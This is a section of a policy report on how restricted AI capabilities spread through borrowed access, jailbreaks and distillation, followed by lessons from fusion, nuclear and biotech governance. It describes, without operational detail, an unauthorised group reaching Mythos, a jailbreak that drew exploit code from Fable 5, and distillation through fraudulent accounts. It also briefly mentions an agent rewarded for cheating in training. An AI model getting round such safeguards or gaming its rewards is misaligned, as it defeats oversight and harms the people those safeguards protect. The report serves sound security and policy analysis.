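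Such a rule would also treat many honest people as suspects. Suppose a company employs 1,000 researchers, 300 of them from a rival country, and three of the researchers are spies, two of them from that country. Excluding everyone from that country would remove two spies and 298 innocent people. The third spy would stay and might attract less suspicion than before.

In 2018 the US Justice Department started the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage. Critics said it cast suspicion on scientists simply for having ties to China. Prosecutors charged Gang Chen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but dropped the case a year later. The department ended the programme in 2022.

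A company can instead watch for employees who copy documents they don't need, hide a second job, or suddenly want access to another team's work. These checks cost money and intrude on everyone's privacy, but they apply to all staff equally. In Ding's case there was plenty to find, since he was copying confidential files and hiding his work for two other companies.

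## How restricted AI spreads without a theft of weights

A company that prevented every theft of its model's weights could still lose exclusive control of the model's capabilities. An outsider can use someone else's login, find a jailbreak, or train another model on the model's answers. Rivals can also build an equally capable model and publish it. Even SL5 protection for the weights would do little to prevent any of this.

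### Borrowed access to Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too good at hacking for general release. It offered the model to about 40 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software. A handful of people in a private online forum began using it the same day, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). Bloomberg relied on an anonymous source and documents. SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account.

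One member of the forum worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and the group used that person's credentials to get in. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that they guessed where the model was from information about Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had taken from Mercor, a company that supplies training data. A leak at one supplier therefore helped outsiders exploit the access they had gained through another.

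The group could run Mythos, but there is no sign that they copied its weights, so Anthropic could end the breach by cutting off their access. Anthropic said it had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the contractor's systems or affected Anthropic's own systems. The group reportedly didn't use Mythos for hacking. But they were still using it when Bloomberg published its story, so Anthropic had either not noticed them or not managed to stop them.

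David Lindner, head of information security at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. Suppose 4,000 people have access and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of letting an outsider in during the year. The chance that at least one does is then 98%. If each person's chance is only 1 in 10,000, it is still 33%. Lindner also concluded that China must already have got in. That is a guess, though a state would find it easier than a group of hobbyists to recruit somebody with a login.

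Anthropic could have lowered the risk by choosing five partners instead of 40, but far less software would have been repaired. Mozilla used Mythos to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser. Doing without contractors could also lower the risk, but it would reduce outside testing, which is one of the few checks on what a company claims about its own products. Jungco notes in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* that AI companies commonly use contractors to test models.

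A developer can make access to a restricted model more secure without reducing the number of people who have it. It can give each person a separate login that works only on an approved device, end a tester's access when the test ends, and investigate any use that doesn't match the partner's stated purpose. None of these measures requires new science, so a failure here reflects poor organisation more than a lack of knowledge.

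### The jailbreak that took Fable 5 offline

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Trusted partners got Mythos 5, and the public got Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model with much stronger safeguards. Only those safeguards kept ordinary customers from using the hacking ability that Anthropic was trying to restrict.

Classifiers, programs that look for dangerous requests, do much of the blocking. They can't always tell an attacker from an engineer checking their own software, so Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A jailbreak that gets slightly past the limit should then reach only harmless material. Anthropic worries more about a "universal" jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities at once. It said nobody had found one for Fable 5, but expected that someone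 eventually would.

Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government used export controls on 12 June to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone.

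The Trump administration said it feared that hostile actors could jailbreak Anthropic's models, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a more general concern about military and intelligence agencies in China and Russia.

Anthropic thought the flaw was minor. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, published the same day, it wrote that the government's letter gave no specific details of the danger. It said the technique essentially meant asking the model to repair a particular program, and that the flaws it had seen in a demonstration were simple and already known. It later tested eight other models, including its much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the same exploit code. By Anthropic's account,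 researchers at CAISI, the government's testing centre, agreed that Fable 5's safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

Anthropic's comparison with other models is good evidence of what the Amazon researchers obtained, even though the company had a lot to lose from admitting a serious flaw. An attacker gains nothing from a jailbreak that yields only what a weaker, unrestricted model would provide. The comparison is weaker evidence of what a more determined person could have got from Fable 5 with a similar method. If the government had reason to think the method could yield more, it didn't publish it. The order was also a strange remedy for a jailbreak, since an American criminal could have used the same technique.

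An earlier dispute with Anthropic makes the government's motives harder to judge. In March, the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that some observers saw the June order as further punishment, while others thought Anthropic had invited it. The security researcher Peter Girnus wrote that a government will eventually believe a company that describes its product "as a munition in every press release."

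The government let more than 100 American companies and agencies return to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 came back the next day, after 19 days offline. In a letter that Reuters saw, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick listed what Anthropic had agreed to do:

- look for security risks and deal with them before others find them;
- work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
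- report malicious activity to the government.

Lutnick added that the department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. As Sobhan reports them, the terms contain no test a model must pass, so neither Anthropic nor its competitors can tell from them what would trigger another shutdown. Anthropic separately promised to give officials early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, tell them about serious jailbreaks, and supply staff and computing power for joint research.

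Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, but that isn't enough protection by itself. If the figure were exactly 99% and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. But about 99 of those attempts would be blocked and flagged, which should be enough to get the account closed. Blocking therefore works much better when a company also keeps records and acts on them, and Anthropic now stores Fable customers' data for 30 days for this reason. Customers lose some privacy as a result, and the new classifier also blocks more harmless programming work.

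Anthropic is drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for rating how bad a jailbreak is. It would measure how much ability the user gains beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack the technique works for, how much effort an attack takes, and how easily others could learn the technique. The Amazon jailbreak would score very low on the first measure. A scale like this could have given both sides specific criteria to argue over in June, although the companies writing it have an interest in keeping the scores low.

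### Learning from another model's answers

In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions, collects its answers, and trains another model to produce similar ones. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. Toner (2026) gives Google's Gemini Flash models as an example in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*. Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, heads a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University.

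The leading American companies forbid customers from using their models' answers to train a competing model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of doing so through more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Share of the total | Abilities it wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
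| MiniMax | More than 13 million | About 79% | Programming, using tools |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | About 21% | Reasoning, programming, operating a computer |
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Under 1% | Reasoning, grading other answers |

That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account. A programmer who sent Claude 20 requests every working day would reach that number in seven weeks, so an average account wouldn't stand out by volume. But use varied widely between accounts. Anthropic says that Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts. If that means fewer than 1,000, they averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each and should have been easier to notice.

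The content of a single request also reveals little, because a request for careful data analysis looks the same whether the customer wants the analysis or training material. A company finds evidence only when it compares accounts and sees thousands of similar requests aimed at one narrow skill. Resellers make this comparison harder. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

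Detectors that catch these accounts also flag honest customers. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, 24,000 of them fraudulent, and its detector catches 90% of the fraudulent ones but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The detector would flag 21,600 fraudulent accounts and almost 100,000 honest ones, so more than four out of five flagged customers would be innocent. The company would lose a lot of business if it banned them all, and it would need a large staff to investigate each one.

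Anthropic has responded by improving its detection, tightening checks on the kinds of account that distillers most often abuse, and sharing information with other companies. It is also working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful as training material. Developers can also hide a model's chain of thought from customers, because written reasoning is especially useful for training, but distillers have tried to get the model to reconstruct it. They also adapt quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

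### The agencies' warning and China's reply

In a joint cybersecurity advisory on 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai as well as the three companies that Anthropic had accused. The agencies wrote that the six had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". That wording does not amount to an accusation that the Chinese government ordered the extraction.

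The agencies advised American companies to look for accounts that use far more than a normal subscriber would, to share what they find, and to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers. Altering responses could harm innocent users. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers with no way of knowing. In the example above, that would happen to almost 100,000 people, some of whom might be relying on the answers for medical or engineering work.

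None of the six companies answered The Next Web's request for comment. The replies have come from Chinese officials instead. A foreign ministry spokesperson urged the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026), published in a Chinese state newspaper, reports that the commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use and threatened countermeasures if Washington punished Chinese companies for it. The ministry had already said in July, in its *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), that many American companies distil Chinese models.

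These replies don't address the fraudulent accounts. A company can use a normal technique on material it obtained dishonestly, and Anthropic says it traced some of the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers. But part of the agencies' evidence is inconsistent. Their list of the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3 includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, seven months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but they didn't make this clear.

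### Is distillation theft?

American officials have called this distillation stealing. Toner describes it more narrowly as a breach of the companies' terms of service. She adds that it might count as improperly acquiring trade secrets if it let a developer recreate a competitor's training data. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* favours sanctions against the Chinese companies, but concedes that whether a model's answers can be trade secrets is a new legal question. It suggests that laws against unauthorised access to computers might fit better, because the distillers used false credentials.

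"Theft" is a misleading word for what happened. Somebody who steals weights takes a file the company never offered to anyone, whereas a distiller buys the company's answers and uses them in a way the contract forbids. "Fraud" is a better description when the accounts are fake. The distinction affects what a government can reasonably do, since most countries leave broken contracts to the civil courts.

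CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that authors, artists and news organisations are suing American AI companies for training on copyrighted work without permission. This weakens the companies' claim that training on other people's work is wrong in itself, though it doesn't excuse anybody who opens thousands of false accounts. The White House has tried to make a distinction by defending "legitimate" distillation while accusing Moonshot of copying Fable, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

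### How much ability does it transfer?

The agencies called distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". Toner thinks distillation is unlikely to be the main reason that Chinese developers keep up. In her view, it can speed up or replace some stages of training but can't reproduce a whole model. She also considers Chinese researchers "genuinely innovative". *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by an AI researcher, argues that answers from frontier models give a new model a useful start in reasoning, but that Chinese progress wouldn't slow much without them.

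The amount of text collected doesn't by itself show how much a developer gained from it. If each exchange in Anthropic's report produced 1,000 words, the three campaigns together collected 16 billion words, less than 1% of the trillions that developers use to train a frontier model. But a worked solution to a hard programming problem teaches a model far more than the same number of words from an ordinary web page. Some developers also need such material more than others. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* explains that independent Chinese companies are short of good data, while those that belong to a large technology group can get data from its other businesses.

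Moonshot's Kimi K3 is the most revealing case. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, accused the company of distilling Fable to build K3 and of acquiring banned Nvidia chips (Quartz, 2026). But Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, when Fable 5 had been on sale for only about 18 days because of the shutdown in June. Unless Moonshot had access by some other route, that was enough time to improve K3 in the last stages of training but not to build most of its abilities. China's commerce ministry cited the short interval as one reason for rejecting the accusation.

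Toner's view is probably closer to the truth than the agencies'. If so, a developer that stopped all distillation would delay its competitors somewhat but wouldn't keep its lead. Anthropic also has a reason to emphasise distillation, because it supports American export controls on chips and argues that distillation campaigns make rapid Chinese progress look more independent than it is.

The safety concern is more persuasive than the commercial one. Anthropic warns that a distilled model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. A model that refuses to help with a biological weapon won't provide answers for training another model to help with one. But its other answers will still improve the new model's general reasoning and programming, and the new model's developer may never train it to refuse dangerous requests.

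### How long a lead lasts

Competitors will catch up even if nobody distils anything, and many of them publish their weights. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best proprietary ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into a single index. Its earlier estimate was three months.

Other estimates differ. *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can prepare a model for public questions, deliberately or not, so the longer estimate may better reflect how the models compare on unfamiliar work. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses another index and finds that the gap has varied between about two and ten months.

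Epoch's four-month average predates Kimi K3. On Moonshot's own tests, K3 generally beat GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 but trailed Fable 5, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 were both less than three months old at the time.

A developer that plans to publish a model's weights could leave material about cyberattacks out of the training data. This should be harder to undo than training the model to refuse, because someone would have to teach the model what was left out. But anyone who downloads the weights can try to do so, and a model that is good at programming in general may work out much of the missing material itself. A company that guards its own model also can't stop other developers from publishing the weights of theirs.

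Guarding a model therefore gives people time, perhaps four to ten months, and the benefit depends on how they use it. They can do a lot in computer security. Mozilla's 271 repairs removed flaws that an attacker with a similar model might otherwise have found later. But a repair protects people only after they install it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes how GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before the fixes had reached users. A published fix shows an attacker where the flaw is, so slow updates are more dangerous than they used to be.

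Suppose a restricted model finds a set of flaws in its first month, engineers take another month to repair them, and customers take three months to install the repairs. The last customers are safe after five months. If an equally capable open model arrives after four months, attackers have a month to use it against customers who haven't installed the repairs. Faster updates would remove that month of exposure without anyone guarding the restricted model for longer.

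A few extra months to prepare help much less against biological weapons than against cyberattacks, because a software update can't protect people from a new virus. Governments could use the time to order better disease monitoring or protective equipment, but putting most of it in place would take years.

A company can lengthen its lead by keeping a model internal, because outsiders can't jailbreak or distil a model they can't access. If it does so for three months and a similar open model appears four months after release, its lead is seven months. The public benefits from the extra three months only if the company uses them for defence, as Anthropic and OpenAI did when they warned the government about weak cryptography. If the company uses them to build an even stronger model, defenders will have more to prepare for without gaining any time.

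## What nuclear fusion and other dual-use technologies can teach

A company that guards its model well gains perhaps four to ten months before competitors catch up. Keeping advanced AI contained for longer would take restraint by many developers. Societies have tried to contain other dual-use technologies, which have both valuable peaceful uses and dangerous ones. Nuclear reactions can power or destroy a city, and encryption can hide criminals' messages as well as banks'. Some of those attempts worked, but they offer guidance only if the reasons they worked also apply to AI.

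### How to test an analogy

Any two technologies have something in common. Heninger (2025), in *Racing Towards Fusion and AI*, lists several similarities between AI and nuclear fusion, and one of them is that both "feel futuristic". That is true, but it has no bearing on whether anyone can control them. A better test starts with the features that made control succeed or fail in the older case, and then checks whether AI shares them. Five features matter most:

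1. Is there a scarce physical ingredient? If nobody can build the technology without a rare material, inspectors can track the material instead of everyone who understands the science.
2. How easy is it to copy? Someone who steals plutonium leaves less of it behind, so the owner may notice. Someone who copies a file leaves the original intact.
3. Who owns the work? A government can order its own laboratory to stop, but it needs a law, a contract or persuasion to stop a company.
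4. How visible is the work from outside? People will keep an agreement to hold back only if they can tell whether others are keeping it.
5. How large is the reward for being first? If the second to arrive does almost as well, waiting costs little.

### How fusion research became open

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei, usually two forms of hydrogen called deuterium and tritium, and releases a great deal of energy. A hydrogen bomb does this in an instant, while a power plant would have to do it steadily, in a gas called a plasma at about 100 million degrees, which no solid container can hold. Most researchers confine the plasma with magnetic fields. Others use lasers to crush a tiny pellet of fuel so quickly that it fuses before it can fly apart, a method called inertial confinement.

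Governments began fusion research in secret. *The Origins of Euratom's Research on Controlled Thermonuclear Fusion* (Curli, 2022) dates the American, British and Soviet programmes to 1951 and describes how the three countries competed to control fusion first. *Sherwood's roots*, from the Sherwood Fusion Theory Conference, describes a secret meeting of the American programme, Project Sherwood, in February 1957. It took place at a cinema in Berkeley, California, that opened to the public at night.

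In April 1956, Igor Kurchatov, who directed the Soviet Union's main nuclear institute, revealed Soviet fusion research in a lecture at Harwell, Britain's leading nuclear laboratory. According to *60 years ago*, a history by the international fusion project ITER, British physicists learned of six years of Soviet work very similar to their own. Secrecy had made both countries repeat each other's research without giving either much of a lead.

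Secrecy also made it harder to catch mistakes. In January 1958 British scientists announced a breakthrough with a machine called Zeta, but they had misread their results. ITER's *Sixty years ago* says this "fiasco" showed that fusion research needed to be made public, and Curli thinks it hastened declassification. In September 1958, at a United Nations conference in Geneva, all three governments announced that they were opening up their fusion research.

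They did so partly to improve relations, but they were also giving away less than they had once expected, because fusion had turned out to be much harder than scientists had hoped. Curli quotes a report from Geneva by Felice Ippolito, the secretary-general of Italy's nuclear agency, who found that industrial uses were still "very far ahead" and the research was at a "university stage". Ippolito thought this was probably why the Soviet delegates talked so freely about fusion and so little about every other nuclear subject. Even then, Britain protected its lead. It resisted a joint European programme that year, in part because it did not want to collaborate with countries far behind it.

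The most famous act of openness came a decade later. In 1968 Soviet scientists reported that they had heated plasma to 10 million degrees in T-3, a ring-shaped magnetic machine called a tokamak, and confined it about ten times longer than anyone else had. Western scientists doubted this, so Lev Artsimovich, the head of Soviet fusion research, invited a British team to measure the temperature independently. According to ITER's *Off to Russia with a thermometer*, the team reached Moscow in the spring of 1969 with five tonnes of equipment and opened the machine to fit windows for a laser.

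The moving electrons in a plasma slightly shift the colour of laser light that hits them. Hotter electrons move faster and spread the colours more widely, so the team could calculate the temperature from the spread. The British scientists had measured about 88 bursts of plasma by early August. Their paper in *Nature*, *Measurement of the Electron Temperature by Thomson Scattering in Tokamak T3* (1969), reported temperatures of up to 1,000 electronvolts, or nearly 12 million degrees, confirming the Soviet claim. Princeton's laboratory immediately decided to turn its main machine into a tokamak and matched the T-3 results six months later.

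This was a strong outside check because the visitors brought their own instruments and published what they found. The investigators who went into OpenAI in 2026 had much less independence. An AI company also has less to gain from admitting evaluators than the Soviet scientists had from inviting the visitors, because the evaluators are there to look for failures, whereas the visitors were invited to confirm a success.

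Fusion cooperation outlasted the Cold War. *Bridges in the Times of Walls* traces ITER to a 1985 summit at which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev called for wider collaboration. The European Union, the United States, Russia, China, India, Japan and South Korea are building the reactor together in France. Curli notes that the project has been controversial and that its prospects are unclear, so the example doesn't show that sharing work among governments speeds it up, though people who want AI to advance more slowly might not mind that.

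Inertial confinement research stayed secret for much longer. Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, had a classified laser fusion programme by 1963, according to Mehlhorn's *From KMS Fusion to HB11 Energy and Xcimer Energy* (2024). Crushing a fuel pellet involves some of the same physics as designing a hydrogen bomb, and the government's secrecy rules applied to private companies as well as its own laboratories. Nagle's *How Cold War secrecy helped fuel the latest fusion energy breakthrough* describes how patents from one such company, KMS Fusion, led to some declassification. But officials didn't decide to release significant parts of Livermore's work until December 1993, 35 years after the 1958 Geneva conference, as Physics Today's *Veil of Secrecy is Lifted from Parts of Livermore's Laser Fusion Program* (1994) reports.

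The two kinds of fusion research shared a peaceful goal and a scientific field, so different attitudes among scientists are unlikely to explain the extra 35 years. They differed mainly in military value. Armed forces already use AI, so it is closer to laser fusion in this respect.

### Why a fusion plant is a smaller weapons risk

A fission bomb splits heavy nuclei and needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. A hydrogen bomb needs a fission bomb to set it off, so a country without these materials can't build either. A fission power plant runs on uranium and produces plutonium as a by-product. A fusion plant that runs on deuterium and tritium normally contains hardly any of the materials a bomb-maker needs.

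Fusion carries some proliferation risk because it releases a lot of neutrons, which can turn ordinary uranium or thorium into weapons material. Ball, Peterson and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Risk of Proliferation via Fissile Material Breeding*, calculated that a government that misused one compact design could make enough for a bomb in less than six months. The Andlinger Center's *Fusion and Fission* (2016) puts the time at about a week for a larger plant, plus a few weeks to install equipment. A fusion plant could also supply tritium to a country that already had fission bombs and wanted more powerful ones.

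Inspectors would have a great advantage, though, because a country that operates only fusion plants has no good reason to keep uranium or thorium. Finding either would be strong evidence of cheating. *Nonproliferation and fusion power plants* (2022) adds that operators could generally shut down a misused plant immediately with few repercussions. Ball and colleagues cite an earlier study that concluded that, with proper inspection, fusion poses a lower weapons risk than fission.

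Inspectors have no such clue with AI, because people can use the same model file to repair a hospital's software or to break into it. AI companies are supposed to have powerful models, so finding one there isn't evidence of misuse. That evidence has to come from what people do with the model.

### Containment as part of the job

In 2015 the journal *Science* interviewed Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the leading AI textbook (*Artificial intelligence. Fears of an AI pioneer* (2015)). *Artificial Intelligence expert likens AI dangers to nuclear weapons* (Sophos News) reports that Russell compared "unlimited amounts of energy" with "unlimited amounts of intelligence" and said that both seem wonderful until one thinks of the risks. Russell thought the main danger was that people would give AI systems objectives that leave out things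 humans care about. He therefore argued that AI students should learn to treat human values as central to their work, "as containment is central to the goals of fusion research" (quoted in Gray (2015), *'Artificial Intelligence is as dangerous as NUCLEAR WEAPONS'*).

Containing the plasma is most of the problem in fusion, so scientists treat it as part of building the machine instead of leaving it to a separate safety team afterward. Russell wanted AI researchers to take a similar attitude and think of a system that pursues the wrong goal as one that doesn't work yet.

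Fusion scientists have to take the attitude that Russell recommends, because if the magnetic field fails, the plasma cools and the reaction stops. The experiment ends, but people nearby are safe. An AI model that escapes its limits can keep working, and may even score better, like the OpenAI agent that was rewarded for cheating in training. The technology therefore doesn't force AI companies to adopt this attitude, though they can choose to.

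A fission plant is a better model of the danger than a fusion plant. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) compares the containment of advanced AI with the control rods and emergency cooling systems that prevent a meltdown. It suggests measures such as "boxing", which means regulating an AI's channels to the world outside its data centre. The 2011 accident at Fukushima shows how such systems can fail. The reactors shut down within seconds of the earthquake, as designed, but the fuel kept giving off heat, and in several reactors it melted after the tsunami knocked out the cooling. Switching off an AI model can similarly fail to remove the danger if a copy is already running somewhere else.

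Russell also saw a limit to the nuclear analogy, because nuclear rules cover "objects and materials", whereas rules for AI would have to cover software that nobody could yet describe. That contrast is weaker now than in 2015, because frontier models have turned out to need enormous numbers of specialised chips, which are physical objects that rules could cover.

### Is racing a choice?

Heninger, who worked on fusion before he turned to AI policy, compares the two industries. Each has around ten major players, and building something impressive in either costs about a billion dollars. He reasons that fusion companies would race as AI companies do if incentives alone decided how companies behave. Instead, they mostly cooperate because they believe "everyone will be happy if anyone succeeds". There is little enmity between them, in the terms of Armstrong and colleagues' race model. Heninger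 concludes that an industry collectively chooses whether to race, through what its leaders do and what its employees expect of them.

His best evidence is a new kind of tape. It contains a superconductor, a material that carries electricity without resistance, and makes magnetic fields twice as strong as those planned for ITER, so a reactor can be an eighth of the size. The group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that first planned a reactor around the tape became a company, Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS). CFS could have kept the tape to itself, but it supplies competitors, and one of them used it in an experiment before CFS did. The companies also share simulations and measuring equipment.

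CFS may also have a commercial reason to share the tape. Heninger repeats an unconfirmed rumour that CFS sells it at or below cost in return for shares in the companies that buy it, which would let CFS gain when its competitors succeed. When he asked someone from CFS what they would do if a different design worked better than theirs, the answer was "We'd probably buy them." If the rumour is true, the case is weaker evidence that culture can make companies cooperate, but it suggests a practical way to make cooperation profitable.

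One large fusion company, Helion, is more secretive than the others and more willing to talk about a race, but Heninger points out that this hasn't stopped the others from cooperating. He also says that China belongs to ITER and has long worked with foreign scientists, though he admits he is confused about China's recent plans. Most of his evidence comes from people he has met in the industry. He knows AI less well, and a reader on LessWrong, the forum where he published the essay, wondered whether he was comparing fusion researchers he had met with AI companies he had read about in the news.

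Another reader, mishka, objected that fusion has not yet had its "GPT-3 moment". OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 convinced many people that AI was about to work, and mishka thinks AI research became fiercely competitive around then. On this view, fusion companies are friendly because they don't yet have much to fight over. Heninger replied that he expects CFS, which is building an experimental reactor called SPARC, to supply at least three other start-ups even after SPARC's plasma releases more than five times the power that goes into heating it. He expects the same when CFS first sells electricity.

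Fusion's history makes that prediction look optimistic. Governments kept the research secret while they hoped for quick results and opened it up when success seemed remote. Now that success seems closer, people are again describing fusion as a competition. A policy paper from the Center for Global Security Research (2026), based at the Livermore weapons laboratory, describes countries as "racing to be the first to commercialize" fusion. A centre at a weapons laboratory may be quick to see a race, and the paper is describing countries rather than companies. Still, how people in the field behave seems to depend at least partly on how close they think success is.

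A reader called bhishma argued that AI, unlike fusion, may be a winner-take-all technology. Fusion would replace other sources of electricity, while AI could transform almost every kind of work, and whoever built it first might be impossible to catch. Heninger answered that this is plausible but not obvious. Cheap energy drove the industrial revolution and helped make Britain the dominant power for two centuries, so fusion researchers could make a similar claim about their own technology, but they choose not to.

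But a company that opens its first fusion plant five years after a competitor can still sell all the electricity it makes. Another reader, AnthonyC, made this point and added that people have to design, approve and build every plant, which takes decades. Software costs almost nothing to reproduce, so an early leader can serve the whole market before anyone else is ready.

The hardest objection to answer is that AI, unlike fusion, can help build better AI. A working fusion plant doesn't speed up the design of the next one, because researchers can already get electricity elsewhere. OpenAI's staff, by contrast, have already used Astra to speed up their own work. Heninger replied that nobody knows whether this process will accelerate out of control, and that leaders could make the race less intense by credibly committing to help others catch up. AnthonyC doubted that such a commitment could be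 credible, since leaders can't bind themselves even to their own published policies. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause a year after this exchange, which supports that doubt.

Heninger is right that incentives don't fully determine how companies behave, and a company can't excuse every shortcut by pointing to its competitors. But the reward for being first is much larger in AI than in fusion, or at least AI companies believe it is, so better norms alone are unlikely to make them cooperate as fusion companies do.

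### Fission: controlling the material

In 1945 spies gave the Soviet Union the design of the American plutonium bomb. The Soviets still took four years to test a copy, largely because they first had to produce the plutonium. Someone who stole a frontier model's weights could start using them almost at once.

Making plutonium or enriched uranium takes large, expensive plants, which governments could control. At first the American government owned the country's entire supply of these materials. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, most other countries promised not to build nuclear weapons and let international inspectors keep account of their nuclear material in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, whereas President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 might have them within a decade or so.

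Inspection is only part of the reason that few countries built nuclear weapons, because many relied on American or Soviet protection and had less need of a bomb. Inspection also failed several times. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In the 1980s Iraq ran a secret programme that inspectors missed because they checked only the sites that Iraq had declared.

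Nuclear control worked as well as it did because fissile material was scarce, states owned most of the dangerous work, and the rival superpowers both wanted to limit the number of countries with nuclear weapons. Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to plutonium. Inspectors can count them and see the huge data centres that house them, but they can't tell from the count whether a company is using the chips to serve customers or to train a more dangerous model.

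### INPO: an industry that policed itself

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Very little radioactivity left the site, but the accident badly damaged public trust in every American nuclear plant. Later that year the companies that ran the plants created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. Its teams, which include experienced staff from other plants, spend weeks watching how people work and then give the plant a confidential grade. INPO's leaders also told chief executives, in front of their peers, how their plants compared with everyone else's.

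American plants became much more reliable over the following decades and had far fewer emergency shutdowns. INPO probably contributed a good deal, though so did stricter government rules and better equipment.

The companies had an unusual reason to care about one another's safety. Another serious accident anywhere could have led the government to close all their plants, even the best-run ones. Most of the companies also sold electricity in separate regions at regulated prices, so they lost no customers by telling another company how to prevent a fault.

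INPO also had help from the industry's insurer, which charged less for plants with better grades, and from the federal regulator, which could close a plant. At Peach Bottom, another plant in Pennsylvania, INPO's repeated criticism had little effect until the regulator shut the reactors down in 1987, after finding that operators had slept on duty. INPO then pressed the company's board, and the company's top executives left. Even so, INPO and the regulator both missed a hole that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Workers found it in 2002.

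The Frontier Model Forum looks like the natural starting point for a similar body in AI, but its members compete directly for customers and staff, so one may gain business when another has an accident. That would change if governments made clear that a disaster at one company would stop work at all of them. Each company would then want to know what its rivals were doing in their test environments. The public would still have to trust the inspectors, because the grades would be confidential.

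### Asilomar: a pause that held

In July 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried, for example, that common gut bacteria might acquire genes linked to cancer and then escape from a laboratory. Scientists generally respected the pause. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work with precautions that matched the risk of each experiment.

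Some of the precautions were physical, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air. Others changed the organism itself. Researchers would use weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside the laboratory, so an escape would do little harm. The nearest equivalent in AI is to leave dangerous material out of a model's training data.

The National Institutes of Health turned the recommendations into rules in 1976. It paid for much of the research and could stop funding anyone who ignored the rules. It relaxed them over the following years, as experience suggested that the experiments were safer than people had feared.

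The pause lasted about seven months and did little more than delay most scientists' work. Relatively few laboratories could do the research, most of them relied on public money, and almost nobody was selling anything yet. Genentech, the first important company in the field, didn't open until 1976. The biologists also left biological weapons off the agenda. The Soviet Union was secretly starting to use the same techniques to develop them, and a voluntary agreement among scientists couldn't have stopped it.

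AI researchers might have managed something similar while their field was small and academic. The leading companies now have tens of billions of dollars in annual revenue, and no public agency can halt their work by withdrawing a grant.

### Encryption: a restriction that failed

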